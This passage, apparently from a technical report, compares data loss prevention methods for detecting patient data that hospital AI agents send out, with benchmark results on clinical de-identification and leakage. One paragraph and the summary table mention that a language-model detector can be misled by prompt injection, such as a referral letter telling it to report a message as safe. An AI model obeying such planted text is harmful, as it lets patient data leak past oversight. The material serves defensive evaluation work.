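Errors in the export can also leave patients out. Microsoft warns that an apostrophe in a name such as O'Neil can make the program misread the columns. Its sample command allows up to 5% of lines to be faulty. If the program skips those lines, the detector will not recognise the patients on them.

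Once the table is in place, the software checks each message in several steps, which Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes:

1. An ordinary pattern picks out possible values for the primary field, which should be a number unique to each patient. Maria's hospital could use `\b\d{7}\b` to find possible record numbers.
2. The software hashes each of these numbers and searches the table for the result.
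3. If it finds a match, it searches the nearby text for the patient's other details, such as a surname or birth date. Microsoft calls these supporting elements.
4. It assigns a confidence level, which rises with the number of supporting elements.

The software finds the number from Maria's request form, 4071826, in the table. Her name and birth date are near it in the form, so the match gets high confidence. The software would also recognise "Ms Okafor (4071826)", because the surname takes the place of the missing keyword. The number in the toner order probably isn't in the table, so the order passes.

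The supporting fields matter because record numbers can match by coincidence. If the hospital has issued two million seven-digit record numbers, the number in the toner order has about a 20% chance of matching one of them by chance. But the order is very unlikely to also contain that patient's surname. Trellix's *Exact data matching*, another vendor's documentation, warns that a single field can easily give a false match and recommends requiring two or more fields from the same record.

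The choice of primary field limits what the method can find. Microsoft advises against using first names or birth dates, because many patients share them. Full names are also a poor choice because they follow no reliable pattern. But if the record number is the only primary field, the software finds no match in "Maria Okafor, born 03/14/1961, has hereditary amyloidosis." There is no record number to look up, so it never checks the name or birth date.

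The hospital could add more primary fields, such as phone numbers, up to a maximum of ten. Each needs a fairly strict pattern, because a loose one makes the software look up so many values that it may slow down or time out. Microsoft warns that it can then miss real matches, and that the same can happen when the values in a primary field recur across many rows.

### When the text differs from the patient table

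Exact data matching compares characters, not meanings, so it can miss a value that is written differently. Purview can ignore differences in capitalization and punctuation, which lets 03-14-1961 match 03/14/1961 but not "14 March 1961".

A missing zero in a date can prevent a match. Skyhigh Security's *EDM Data Normalization Enhancements* shows that the company's product did not match 05/12/2025 with 5/12/2025 until an update added more date formats. The updated version also accepts the day and month in either order, so both 1/9/1991 and 9/1/1991 match a stored date of 1991/09/01. This catches more birth dates but also matches some wrong ones. None of the added formats has the month in words, though an agent might well write a date that way in a letter.

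Purview can still report Maria's data after a date is changed if the record number and surname match, though perhaps with lower confidence. In that case, staff will see an alert only if the hospital's policy acts on lower-confidence matches.

Changes to the record number are more serious, because the check starts by finding that number. If an agent writes 407-1826, the pattern `\b\d{7}\b` does not match it. Setting the table to ignore hyphens does not help, because according to Microsoft this setting does not affect the pattern that finds the number. The hospital needs a pattern that matches the number with or without the hyphen.

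Nicknames cause a smaller problem. If everyone at the clinic calls Maria "Mia", the first name won't match, but her surname and record number will. A hyphenated surname could cause more trouble, because Purview treats a hyphenated name as a single word by default, so "Okafor-Lewis" would not match "Okafor" in the table. A hospital that knows about such variants could add them in another column.

The hospital could also add each patient's diagnosis to the table as a supporting field, since Purview can compare up to five consecutive words. "Hereditary amyloidosis" would then strengthen the match on Maria's request form. "Hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis with heart failure" has six words, so the hospital would have to shorten it or find another way to detect it. A diagnosis in the table would only help in texts that also contain the record number.

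By default, Purview looks for supporting details only within 300 characters of the record number. In a two-page letter, an agent might put Maria's name at the top and her record number at the bottom, more than 300 characters from any other detail in the table. Palo Alto Networks' *Customizable Proximity Distance for Enterprise Data Loss Prevention (E-DLP) Exact Data Matching* acknowledges that fixed limits miss such cases, and the company's product lets customers set a distance between 25 and 5,000 characters. A longer distance makes an unrelated name more likely to count as support.

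The detector also misses patients who are not yet in the table. Microsoft allows up to five refreshes every 24 hours, each of which replaces the whole table. Its sample script runs once a week, at 2 a.m. on Sunday. On that schedule, a patient who first registers at 9 a.m. on Monday would be missing for nearly six days. Five evenly spaced refreshes a day would cut the maximum wait to just under five hours, plus the time needed to export and upload the table. Even then, an agent could be working on a new emergency patient's insurance before the next refresh.

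Microsoft recommends using exact data matching together with ordinary patterns. An exact match is strong evidence, so it can raise an alert on a few records, while the pattern raises one only when there are more possible matches. The pattern gives new patients some protection, but a minimum count high enough to avoid false alarms would still let a single new patient's data through.

### Document fingerprints

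Fingerprints match passages of text instead of single values, so they can detect a sentence from Maria's cardiology note that contains no name or number.

The software first removes spaces, punctuation and capital letters, so that changes to them don't affect the comparison. It then takes every sequence of *k* characters, known as a k-gram. If *k* is 5, "scan report" becomes "scanreport", which contains six k-grams: scanr, canre, anrep, nrepo, repor and eport. The software hashes each k-gram into a number, so two documents that share a k-gram also share its hash.

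Keeping every hash could take more space than the documents themselves, so the software keeps only a selection. It cannot keep every tenth hash, because one extra character at the start of a copy would shift all the positions and change which hashes are kept. An earlier method kept hashes that were divisible by a fixed number. This coped with shifted text, but the software would miss a copy of any passage that contained no such hash. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, found passages with no such hash that were longer than an average web page.

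Their solution was to slide a window along the hashes and keep the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, the software keeps the one further to the right. In their worked example, the hashes begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, and the window holds four of them. The first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the software keeps 17. The next window contains 74, 42, 17 and 98. Its smallest hash is the same 17, so the software keeps nothing new. The full example has 17 hashes, of which the software keeps five.

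This method guarantees that the software will find any shared passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, where *w* is the number of hashes in a window. A passage of that length contains *w* k-grams, enough to fill one window, so two documents that share the passage also share that window. The choice of hash depends only on what is in the window, so the software keeps the same hash for both documents. Shared passages shorter than *k* characters produce no match, except in the rare case where two different k-grams have the same hash.

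For example, a hospital could set *k* to 30 and *w* to 21, which would guarantee a match for any shared passage of at least 50 characters. The software would then keep about one hash in 11 on random data. Schleimer and colleagues proved that any method that selects hashes using only each window's contents must keep at least three-quarters as many.

The sentence copied from Maria's note has 76 letters, so these settings guarantee a match if the hospital has fingerprinted the note. But suppose the agent rewrites it as "The heart ultrasound shows a thickened wall in the left ventricle, and the ejection fraction is preserved." The longest sequence the two versions share is "ejectionfraction", which has 16 letters and is shorter than one k-gram, so nothing matches even though the medical content is the same. Lowering *k* to 10 and *w* to 7 would catch this sentence, because it guarantees a match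 on any 16 shared characters, but the software would also flag every other note that mentions an ejection fraction.

Standard wording causes a similar problem. Clinical notes often include template paragraphs, such as instructions for taking a medicine. If the hospital fingerprints all its notes, a harmless leaflet with the same paragraph could match thousands of them. The hospital also has to fingerprint new notes as doctors write them, because the software can only recognise text it has already processed.

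Products differ in the kinds of data they are designed to fingerprint. Trend Micro's *Fingerprints* describes a product that takes several fingerprints from each document and works best with reports, emails and articles. It can recognise a document after someone has partly altered it. This approach would suit clinical notes.

Microsoft designed its version for standard forms. The administrator uploads a blank form, and Purview creates a fingerprint from the printed wording, which it can then use to recognise completed copies. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* gives the example of a health insurance form. If Maria's hospital fingerprinted its blank prior authorisation form, the detector would fire when an agent emailed a completed copy. The fingerprint contains no patient data, so the detector would fire on any patient's form, and even on a blank one.

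An organisation can have only about 100 of these fingerprints, far too few for the notes of every patient. Each template must have between 256 and 204,800 characters. The software does not detect forms in password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files larger than 4 MB. A scanned fax of Maria's completed form would therefore go undetected, and faxes are still common in prior authorisation.

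The administrator also chooses how closely a file has to match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* gives an example with 50% for low confidence, 70% for medium and 90% for high. It advises against exact matching for most documents, because converting a file to PDF or adding a header can change the text slightly.

Microsoft's explanations of partial matching are not entirely consistent. One page describes the percentage as the share of the file's text that must match the fingerprint. By that definition, adding text to a form lowers its score. A form with 2,000 characters of printed wording and 3,000 characters of pasted notes would match at 40%, and a 50% threshold would miss it. An agent that pastes too much into a form would then be harder to detect than one that fills it in briefly. According to the same page, the software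 also does not detect documents that lack some of the form's original text, although partial matching should find at least some of them. A hospital would need to test partial matching on its own forms.

Form fingerprints have another weakness with agents, which can send the insurer the same information through a tool call instead of the form. The call lacks the printed wording that the detector recognises but still contains every detail about Maria.

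### Classifiers that label words

Classifiers learn from examples, so nobody has to write a pattern or supply a table of patients. One common type splits text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and labels each one as a name, a date, a place or none of these. Its developers train it on text in which people have marked the identifiers.

The model uses the surrounding words as well as the token itself. It can learn that "Rose" is probably a patient in "Rose reported chest pain" but not in "her pulse rose". It can label "14 March 1961" as a date without a separate pattern for that format, and it can find the name of a patient who arrived ten minutes ago. But it can mistake a disease for a person, as with Fabry disease, which is named after a doctor.

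On Maria's request form, such a model should label the name, the birth date and probably the record number. In the agent's summary, it might label "Alder Falls" as a place and, if its training included ages, "in her sixties" as an age. It should not label the description of her disease, because a disease is not a name, date or place. The copied sentence contains nothing to label. The toner order contains a date, so the hospital would need a rule that did not raise an alert for dates alone.

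Purview has ready-made detectors for people's names, addresses and medical terms. Customers cannot edit these detectors but can combine them with patterns. For example, Microsoft suggests that a rule for health data should require both a full name and a number. This reduces false alarms but misses messages that identify a patient by number alone.

Labelling words takes more computing than matching a pattern, because the model has to process every token in its context. The vendor hoop.dev's list of detectors, *Microsoft Presidio*, does not recommend the ones for last names and locations when speed is important, but has no such warning for medical record numbers. The delay can add up when an agent makes dozens of tool calls for one request, because the agent has to wait for every check that runs before a call goes out.

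### Classifiers that judge a whole text

Other classifiers assign a whole document to a category, such as medical records or invoices. Developers train them on examples from inside and outside the category. The model learns which combinations of words separate the two groups, then scores each new document. The software flags documents that score above a threshold.

Microsoft offers two ready-made classifiers that are relevant to Maria's request. "Healthcare" covers medical services, diagnoses, treatment and insurance claims. "Health/Medical forms" covers patient information, medical histories and prior authorisation requests. The request form should fall into both. The copied sentence and the summary contain no name or number, but "Healthcare" might detect them by their medical language, although very short texts contain little for any classifier to analyse.

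A whole-text classifier recognises the subject of a document but can't tell whether the document is about a real patient. A public leaflet on amyloidosis is healthcare content, and so is almost everything an agent sends to an insurer. This method is therefore more useful for an agent that should never handle medical text, such as one that orders office supplies, than for one that prepares scan requests.

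Both these Microsoft classifiers support only English, so the hospital cannot rely on them to recognise Maria's discharge letter if an agent translates it into Spanish for a relative. Microsoft also warns customers not to use its ready-made classifiers as their only means of detection.

Hospitals can train their own classifiers. Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* recommends a large and varied set of examples, including documents that the ready-made classifier flagged wrongly. These examples teach the model the hospital's jargon. Microsoft also limits custom classifiers to English.

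Preparing a custom classifier can take longer than using it. Microsoft's *Classify data using trainable classifiers* describes an earlier process that required 50 to 500 positive examples and began with a 7-to-14-day scan of the organisation's content. Microsoft (2024) announced a replacement with faster training and automatic testing. Once trained, such a classifier produces one score per document, so it usually adds less delay than a language model that writes out an answer.

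### Language models as detectors

A hospital can also ask a language model whether a text contains patient data. The model has already learned from a large amount of general text, so the hospital can write instructions instead of collecting examples. For Maria's request, the instructions might be: "The insurer asked for the latest heart scan. List any details about the patient that it does not need."

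This is the only method here that can readily take a message's purpose into account. It could flag a genetic test report included in a request for a scan, where it does not belong. It could also flag that a woman in her sixties with a rare disease in a small town might be identifiable, which the other detectors are not built to do. Its reliability depends on the model and the instructions, and the hospital has to test both.

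The model needs context from the hospital to judge whether a message is a leak. If it receives the summary without the recipient's address, it cannot determine whether the text is going to Maria's insurer or to a stranger. It also cannot take into account that Alder Falls has 2,400 residents unless it learned that in training or can look it up.

A language model is usually the slowest detector because it has to process the instructions and the whole text, then write its answer one token at a time. If each check took two seconds and an agent's task involved 40 messages and tool calls, checking them one after another would add 80 seconds. To reduce the delay, the hospital could check only messages that leave its systems. It could also run the checks afterwards, but then they could not block a leak.

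This kind of detector itself receives the patient data, so an outside company that runs it needs a HIPAA contract with the hospital. Unlike a regular expression, it can also be misled by prompt injection, for example if a referral letter tells it to report that the message is safe.

### Choosing and combining the methods

Microsoft recommends exact data matching for known patients and ordinary patterns for people not in the hospital's records. It suggests combining fingerprints with patterns for forms containing personal data, and using trained classifiers for documents whose structure varies.

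A hospital could run several of these detectors on the same message, starting with the fastest. Patterns and exact matches could catch Maria's record number almost immediately, and a language model could then examine messages going to an unfamiliar recipient. But combining methods does not always improve detection. Flagging a message when any one method finds something catches more leaks but also produces every method's false alarms. Requiring two methods to agree reduces false alarms but misses any leak that either method misses.

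Most of these detectors also flag data regardless of who receives it, so the hospital has to add rules about senders and recipients. Microsoft describes how a company can stop most employees from emailing patent applications but exempt its legal department. A hospital could exempt its billing office in a similar way. An agent that sends email from a billing account would then be exempt too, even when it sends an insurer far more data than the insurer asked for.

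| Method | What it needs in advance | What it recognises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Patterns, keywords, a distance limit and a count threshold | Numbers and dates in expected formats, and listed terms | Unlabelled record numbers if the rule requires a keyword; diagnoses described in words that are not on a list |
| Exact data matching | A current table of patients and a pattern for each primary field | Known patients' numbers, with other details nearby as support | New patients, values in a different format, and text without a primary field |
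| Document fingerprints | The original documents or blank forms | Copied passages and completed forms | Rewritten text, documents nobody has fingerprinted and, in Purview, image-only or password-protected files |
| Classifier that labels words | A model trained on text with marked identifiers | Names, dates and places, including those of new patients | Patients identifiable only from a combination of details such as a rare disease |
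| Classifier that judges a whole text | Examples inside and outside each category | Medical subject matter, even without a name | Whether the text concerns a real patient |
| Language model with instructions | Instructions, and details of the task and recipient | Potentially, identifying combinations of details and data the task does not need | Anything that depends on facts it lacks; it may also obey instructions hidden in the text |

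## Benchmarks of detectors on clinical and personal text

Most public tests of these detectors come from research on de-identifying medical records. They measure what each method can find in a given kind of text. Scores for pattern matching alone range from 0% to 88.9%, mainly because the test sets differed in content. A detector that scores well at removing identifiers also won't necessarily score well at raising alerts, which is the job of DLP software.

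### Hospital notes

In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), the best detector came close to the accuracy of clinicians. The study compared four purpose-built tools and five language models on 3,650 records from Oxford University Hospitals, mostly imaging and tissue reports. Two clinicians marked the identifying words in each record and resolved disagreements by discussion. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service found 95.0% of those words, with 92.8% precision. A single clinician, scored against a senior colleague, found 98.6% with 96.7% precision. Whenever the clinicians disagreed, it was because one of them had overlooked a word.

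The Azure result is weak evidence of how well Azure detects patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients and the rest belonged to staff. Azure's recall for record numbers, which matter more in a case like Maria Okafor's, was 91.3%.

The tests ran between April and June 2024, so the language models are now old. The best of them, a version of GPT-4 given ten worked examples, found 92.4% of the identifying words (its recall) with a precision of 87.4%. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.949 on general tissue reports but 0.672 on X-ray reports of muscles and bones. Some smaller models found most identifiers only by removing large amounts of harmless text. Phi-3-mini, for example, had a recall of 90.4% but a precision of 29.7%.

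As supplied, AnonCAT, another purpose-built tool, found only 23.6% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After further training on 365 local records, it found 98.7% of phone numbers, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. A hospital that adapts a detector to its own records therefore needs to retest it on every kind of identifier.

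Small models can remove identifiers well if a hospital trains them for the task. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, trained Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a good personal computer, on French notes by emergency nurses in Bordeaux. They tested it on 3,000 other notes, 935 of which contained identifiers. The model removed every identifier from 872 of the 935, a note-level recall of 93.26%. It found 96.25% of the individual identifiers, with a precision of 97.21%.

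Only one of the 63 notes that failed still contained a patient's name. Places caused 44 of the failures, mostly names of health or social care facilities. Language models also often missed places in *SHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of 1,381 varied clinical notes. The best models had an average recall of 90% across categories, but none found more than 66% of locations. A detector with a high overall score could still miss Maria's town.

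Detectors also struggle with identifiers that only local people would recognise. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers with a precision of 88.3%. Stanford's TiDE, which combines patterns with a model that labels names, found 75.9%. In one representative run, 61 of Sonnet's misses were local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH" and the names of its buildings. Adding four kinds of local identifier to Sonnet's instructions helped it find 48 of the 61, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also removed more clinical content.

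Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested detection methods separately and together on intensive-care nursing notes. Patterns found 25.7% of the identifiers, a classifier trained on clinical notes found 87.0%, and a language model running on a single workstation found 95.6%. Together they found 98.7%, but their precision was only 56.2%, so nearly half of their detections were wrong. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it rejected so many real identifiers that recall fell by 24.6 percentage points, while precision rose by only 3.3 points. Burkin built the toolkit and used these notes to adjust it. On notes set aside for the final test, the combination that gave priority to recall found 98.9% of the identifiers.

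### Personal data beyond clinical notes

Agents also send emails, structured records and log entries, which look different from a nurse's notes. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these in a benchmark of invented text in 25 languages. It sorts personal details into three levels of sensitivity. The highest includes medical information, religion, ethnicity, criminal offences and dates of birth.

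On a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio, an open-source tool that combines pattern matching with a model for finding names, found 7% of the most sensitive items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, and GPT-4.1 found 74%. Much of the gap is probably because Presidio looks for names and numbers in standard formats, and a phrase such as "allergy to penicillin" is neither. Presidio did better on the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but found only 23%.

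Presidio also found only 2% of shortened details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that summarises a record may well shorten details in this way.

The 77% may overstate the language model's performance on real messages. Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may mention religion or illness more plainly than real messages do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, but these were an easier test in some respects. All the notes were in English, and 72% of the identifiers were dates. The scoring was also more lenient, since a date labelled as a name still counted as found, whereas in REDACT the detector also had to give the right type.

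Some DLP rules need only a category for the whole document. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested this kind of classification on 1,000 invented documents in seven categories. A set of 48 patterns put 52.7% of the documents in the right category, but none of the 100 medical ones. The patterns looked for things like card numbers, social security numbers and cloud access keys, which would not match a diagnosis.

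The patterns may still have raised alerts on medical documents despite scoring 0%, because a medical file labelled as personal information counted as an error. A DLP system might have blocked such a file anyway. The same scoring affected Beam, Dobrovolskyi's own model. Beam labelled 68 of the 100 medical documents correctly and put the other 32 in the categories for personal or confidential information, so as a leak detector it would have flagged all 100.

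### False alarms on harmless text

Dobrovolskyi's benchmark also included 250 harmless documents, some designed to look sensitive. Beam wrongly flagged 2.0% of them and the patterns 12.8%. The commercial language models did much worse, wrongly flagging from 22.4% (Claude Opus 4) to 63.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Beam had an advantage because Dobrovolskyi had created both its training data and the benchmark, while the commercial models received the same prompt without any tuning. Newer versions have since replaced those models, but a hospital still should not assume that a general-purpose model will avoid flagging harmless text.

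Software that screens large volumes of traffic needs a much lower false-positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a small model built at Cisco for this purpose. Hsu and Berlin adjusted each detector they compared so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one kind of identifier. Under this limit, their model recognised 85.4% to 99.9% of the texts that contained a given identifier, depending on its kind and the benchmark.

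The 0.1% limit applies separately to each of the model's 12 categories, so in the worst case it could wrongly flag 1.2% of conversations. The published recall figures do not cover one of those categories, patient ID numbers, because neither benchmark had comparable labels for them. Chatbot conversations are also a poor stand-in for hospital messages, which are full of order numbers, claim numbers and test results. Hsu and Berlin acknowledge that other kinds of traffic may need new thresholds.

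The results also depend heavily on how the benchmark defines an identifier. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel both benchmarks under stricter definitions. On one, their detector recognised 92.3% of texts with social security numbers under the new labels but only 23.7% under the original ones, although its output was the same. The original labels counted many unexplained numbers as identifiers, such as the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was labelled a passport number. The stricter definition makes sense for avoiding false alarms, but it does not penalise a detector for ignoring an unexplained number, and an agent could easily send Maria's record number without saying what it is.

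The highest false-positive rate comes from a very small test. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that screens what employees send to language models. On prompts about healthcare, finance and company secrets, the system found 68.2% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flagged 78.6% of the harmless ones. These percentages fit a test of about 50 prompts, with 22 of 28 harmless ones flagged, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The paper's introduction gives a false-positive rate below 12%, which does not match this result.

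Pattern matching alone found the same share of sensitive prompts in this test and wrongly flagged 50.0% of the harmless ones. Desai and colleagues explain that SafeGPT compares prompts with a store of company knowledge, so it flagged internal terms even in harmless contexts. A hospital could have a similar problem if its detector flagged every disease name. On a simpler test of personal identifiers, SafeGPT flagged no harmless prompts and found 70.0% of the sensitive ones.

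Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the benchmark. The language models in the Texas study flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were genuine identifiers. The Bordeaux models found nine identifiers that the annotators had missed. When two reviewers checked part of Dobrovolskyi's benchmark, they judged the label wrong in 15 of the 25 cases where Beam's output differed from it. Published precision figures can therefore be too low, especially for detectors that find identifiers the annotators missed.

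### Why the scores for patterns differ so much

The highest score for patterns comes from Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, who tested four ways of removing personal details before text reaches a language model. Their patterns caught 88.9% of the details in 100 invented résumés. The other tests gave lower figures:

| Test | Text | Recall of patterns | Recall of another detector |
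|---|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | Invented résumés, with the applicant's name supplied | 88.9% | 100% (Presidio with extra rules) |
| Desai and colleagues | About 50 business prompts | 68.2% | 68.2% (SafeGPT) |
| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | 57.4% | 96.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Burkin | Intensive-care nursing notes | 25.7% | 95.6% (local language model) |
| Dobrovolskyi | Invented medical documents, scored by category | 0% | 68.0% (Beam) |

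The résumés were unusually well suited to pattern matching. Of the nine scored details in each, six had a predictable format, such as an email address or a postcode, and two were the applicant's first and last names, which the software received in advance. The ninth was a referee's name, which the patterns missed in all 100 résumés. If the software had not been given the applicant's name, it would have found only six of the nine details, or 67%.

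The résumés were also easy for Presidio, which found every detail in them but only 7% of the most sensitive items in REDACT. Every résumé was in English and followed the same layout, with names drawn from a short list. The researchers had also given Presidio extra patterns for addresses and birth dates, and a list of words not to treat as names. They caution that the 100% result applies only to these résumés.

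Clinical notes contain more identifiers without a fixed format. Burkin's patterns covered dates, phone numbers, record numbers and email addresses, among others, but still missed about three-quarters of the identifiers in the nursing notes. To predict how well patterns will work, a hospital should first count how many of its identifiers have a format a rule could describe.

Patterns have an advantage in precision. In the Texas notes, 96.4% of their detections were correct. When the researchers added a general-purpose model for finding names, recall rose from 57.4% to 77.3%, but precision fell to 34.4% because the model misclassified medicines, diagnoses and parts of the body as identifiers. Burkin had a similar problem with Presidio. Precision was 4.9% with all of Presidio's detectors switched on alongside a clinical model and patterns. Turning off the general-purpose name model and the detectors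 for web addresses and licence numbers raised precision to 55.0% and lowered recall by two percentage points.

Speed is a weak reason to use patterns alone. In the résumé test, patterns took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per document, compared with 38 milliseconds for Presidio. A design that used a model only for names took 13 milliseconds and also found everything. The language model that received the text typically took about nine seconds, so none of these checks would have caused a noticeable delay.

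### Catching every identifier or just one

De-identification has to catch every identifier, because a single name left in a record can reveal who the patient is. Data loss prevention (DLP) software needs to catch only one to raise an alert. If an email contains a patient's name, birth date and record number, the software can miss two of them and still stop the email.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and is equally likely to catch each identifier, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all *n* identifiers in a message is 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.05ⁿ.

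| Identifiers in the message | Chance of catching all | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.75% |
| 5 | 77% | Over 99.99% |
| 20 | 36% | Almost 100% |

The same detector could therefore be poor at cleaning long records but very good at detecting when an agent sends one out. The discharge summaries in Burkin's final test had an average of 59 identifiers each. A detector with 95% recall would find every identifier in only about 5% of documents that long, but it would almost always find at least one.

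Short messages lack this safety margin. If the only identifier in an agent's message is Maria's record number, the detector misses the message 5% of the time. Agents often write short messages to tools and to each other, and a summary may leave out most of the identifiers in the original record.

The calculation assumes that one miss does not make another more likely, but that assumption failed in the résumé test. The patterns caught 88.9% of the details, and each résumé had nine, so if misses were independent, about 35% of the résumés would have come out fully clean. None did, because the patterns missed the referee's name every time. Used as an alert system, however, the same patterns would have flagged all 100 résumés.

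The Bordeaux study provides a test on real notes, which had an average of about two identifiers each. If the model missed each identifier independently, it would fully clean roughly 92% of the notes, close to the actual 93.3%. But it found nothing in 29 of the 935 notes with identifiers. If half of those 935 notes had only one identifier, independent misses would produce about 18 such failures. Chance alone could explain 29 only if about four in five notes had a single identifier, so the misses probably clustered to some extent. As an alert system, the model would have flagged 906 of the 935 notes, or 96.9%.

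A detector's misses can cluster in messages that it can't handle at all. Suppose a hospital sends 5% of its letters in Spanish, but its classifier reads only English. If the classifier catches every identifier in the English letters and none in the Spanish ones, its recall is still about 95%. But it misses every Spanish letter, however many identifiers the letter contains.

Long documents can also hide failures on short ones. If a detector finds all 95 identifiers in one long letter but misses the only identifier in each of five short messages, its recall is 95%, even though it missed five of the six documents. A hospital choosing DLP software should therefore ask what share of messages containing identifiers the detector catches, and test short messages separately.

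Raising an alert after a single hit also increases false alarms. The Oxford figures imply that Azure wrongly flagged about 0.28% of harmless words. If those errors were independent, a harmless 200-word message would have a 43% chance of containing at least one. The real figure could be lower, because errors may cluster in certain messages and ordinary emails may contain fewer confusing terms than clinical records. A hospital could require two hits before raising an alert, but the software would miss any message that contains only Maria's record number.

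It also matters whose names a detector finds. Nearly all the names in the Oxford records belonged to staff, so a detector could score well on names by finding those of doctors. An alert triggered by the cardiologist's signature would not show whether the message contained Maria's data. Someone preparing records for research may want to remove both staff and patient names, but DLP has to distinguish them.

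### Missing tests of exact matching and fingerprints

A search of preprints found no published test of exact data matching or document fingerprints on patient records. The search did not cover medical journals or vendors' own reports, so such tests may exist. The benchmarks above do not show how often either method would catch a leak from a hospital or how many false alarms it would cause.

Exact matching is hard to benchmark because it needs a table of real patients, which researchers can't publish. Burkin's toolkit includes a detector that looks for names, dates and numbers already in a patient's record, but it had nothing to match against in this test because the nursing notes contain substitute names and come without such a table.

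Palacios and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of matching known identifiers. TiDE can look up a patient's known identifiers, but they turned this feature off for the main comparison because the other detectors had no list of identifiers to use. On a second set of 49 neurology notes, they also ran TiDE with the patients' identifiers supplied. That run could not isolate the effect of matching, because TiDE was also using its patterns and name-finding model.

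In the résumé test, software that matched a known name found the applicant's name in every résumé, even in capital letters, but missed every referee's name. Matching names against a table of patients would have the same limitation. It could help detect Maria's name in her genetic report but would miss her brother's unless he was also a patient at the hospital.

Kuo and colleagues cite a recall of 94.3% for the older approach behind MIMIC, a large public collection of US hospital records. It removed names and other details listed in a database and also searched for patterns. This result suggests that a list of known identifiers can be useful, but the figure covers both methods together and does not measure false alarms in outgoing messages.

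*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) argues that statistical classifiers cannot recognise a partial copy of a confidential document when most of its content is not confidential. This is a reason to use fingerprints to detect copied passages, but it does not show how well they work on clinical notes, where many patients' records share the same template wording.

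A hospital could fill this gap with a trial on its own systems. It could send test messages to an internal address, some containing details of known patients and others containing only similar numbers and standard clinical phrases. The patients should include some who registered after the last update of the table. The hospital should count missed messages and false alarms separately for each method.

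## Tests with summarised, inferred and encoded patient data

The benchmarks on clinical text measured how well detectors find identifiers that are still there. When an agent summarises a record, it may leave none, even if nobody means to hide anything. Suppose Maria Okafor's agent asks an outside scheduling service for an appointment and explains the case in two sentences:

> A 65-year-old woman from Alder Falls has an inherited protein disorder that has thickened the walls of her heart. Her brother carries the same gene, and her cardiologist wants a scan before choosing a treatment.

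Pattern matching, exact data matching and fingerprints have nothing to match in this text, so only classifiers could flag it. They could mark the town and the age, or classify the subject as healthcare. A language model used as a classifier could, with suitable instructions, detect that the details together point to one person. The hospital still has to treat the text as protected health information (PHI) because it names a small town.

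Leaks are easier to detect in summaries that still contain names or other identifiers, as many real ones do. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested six models on texts that included medical and legal documents. The models frequently left personal identifiers in their summaries, and human experts protected privacy much better. Ordinary detectors have a fair chance of finding a name that a model left in. As models get better at removing names, these detectors will have less to find, even though the rest of the summary may still identify the patient.

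### Sensitive details in medical answers

*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of contextual leakage in medicine. The team started with published case reports that contained no names. A language model added invented sensitive facts of four kinds: stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances, and details that could make a patient recognisable. A second model then wrote a clinical question that was easier to answer well with those facts.

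In one example, a patient about to leave hospital lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. An answer can recommend "proper medication storage", but it counts as a leak if it mentions the car. The benchmark has 2,938 such cases, 738 of them for testing. Guan and colleagues counted an answer as leaking if it revealed at least one added fact. They also had GPT-5-mini rate each answer's usefulness from 0 to 5, and ran each model with and without an instruction to protect privacy.

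| Model | Answers with a leak, no instruction | Answers with a leak, with instruction | Usefulness, without and with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 54.6% | 4.89, 4.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 61.4% | 4.71, 4.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 4.72, 4.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 93.2% | 4.14, 4.32 |
| Llama3-70B | 86.3% | 74.1% | 4.19, 4.06 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 85.6% | 4.54, 4.48 |
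| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 89.2% | 83.6% | 4.54, 4.60 |
| Med42-v2-8B (medical) | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.87, 3.71 |

The instruction reduced usefulness only slightly, but it did not reliably stop the leaks. It worked best on details that looked like identifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed 36.1% of these details without the instruction and 6.2% with it, but its rate for mental health facts fell only from 88.3% to 61.1%. The two models built for medicine did no better than the general ones.

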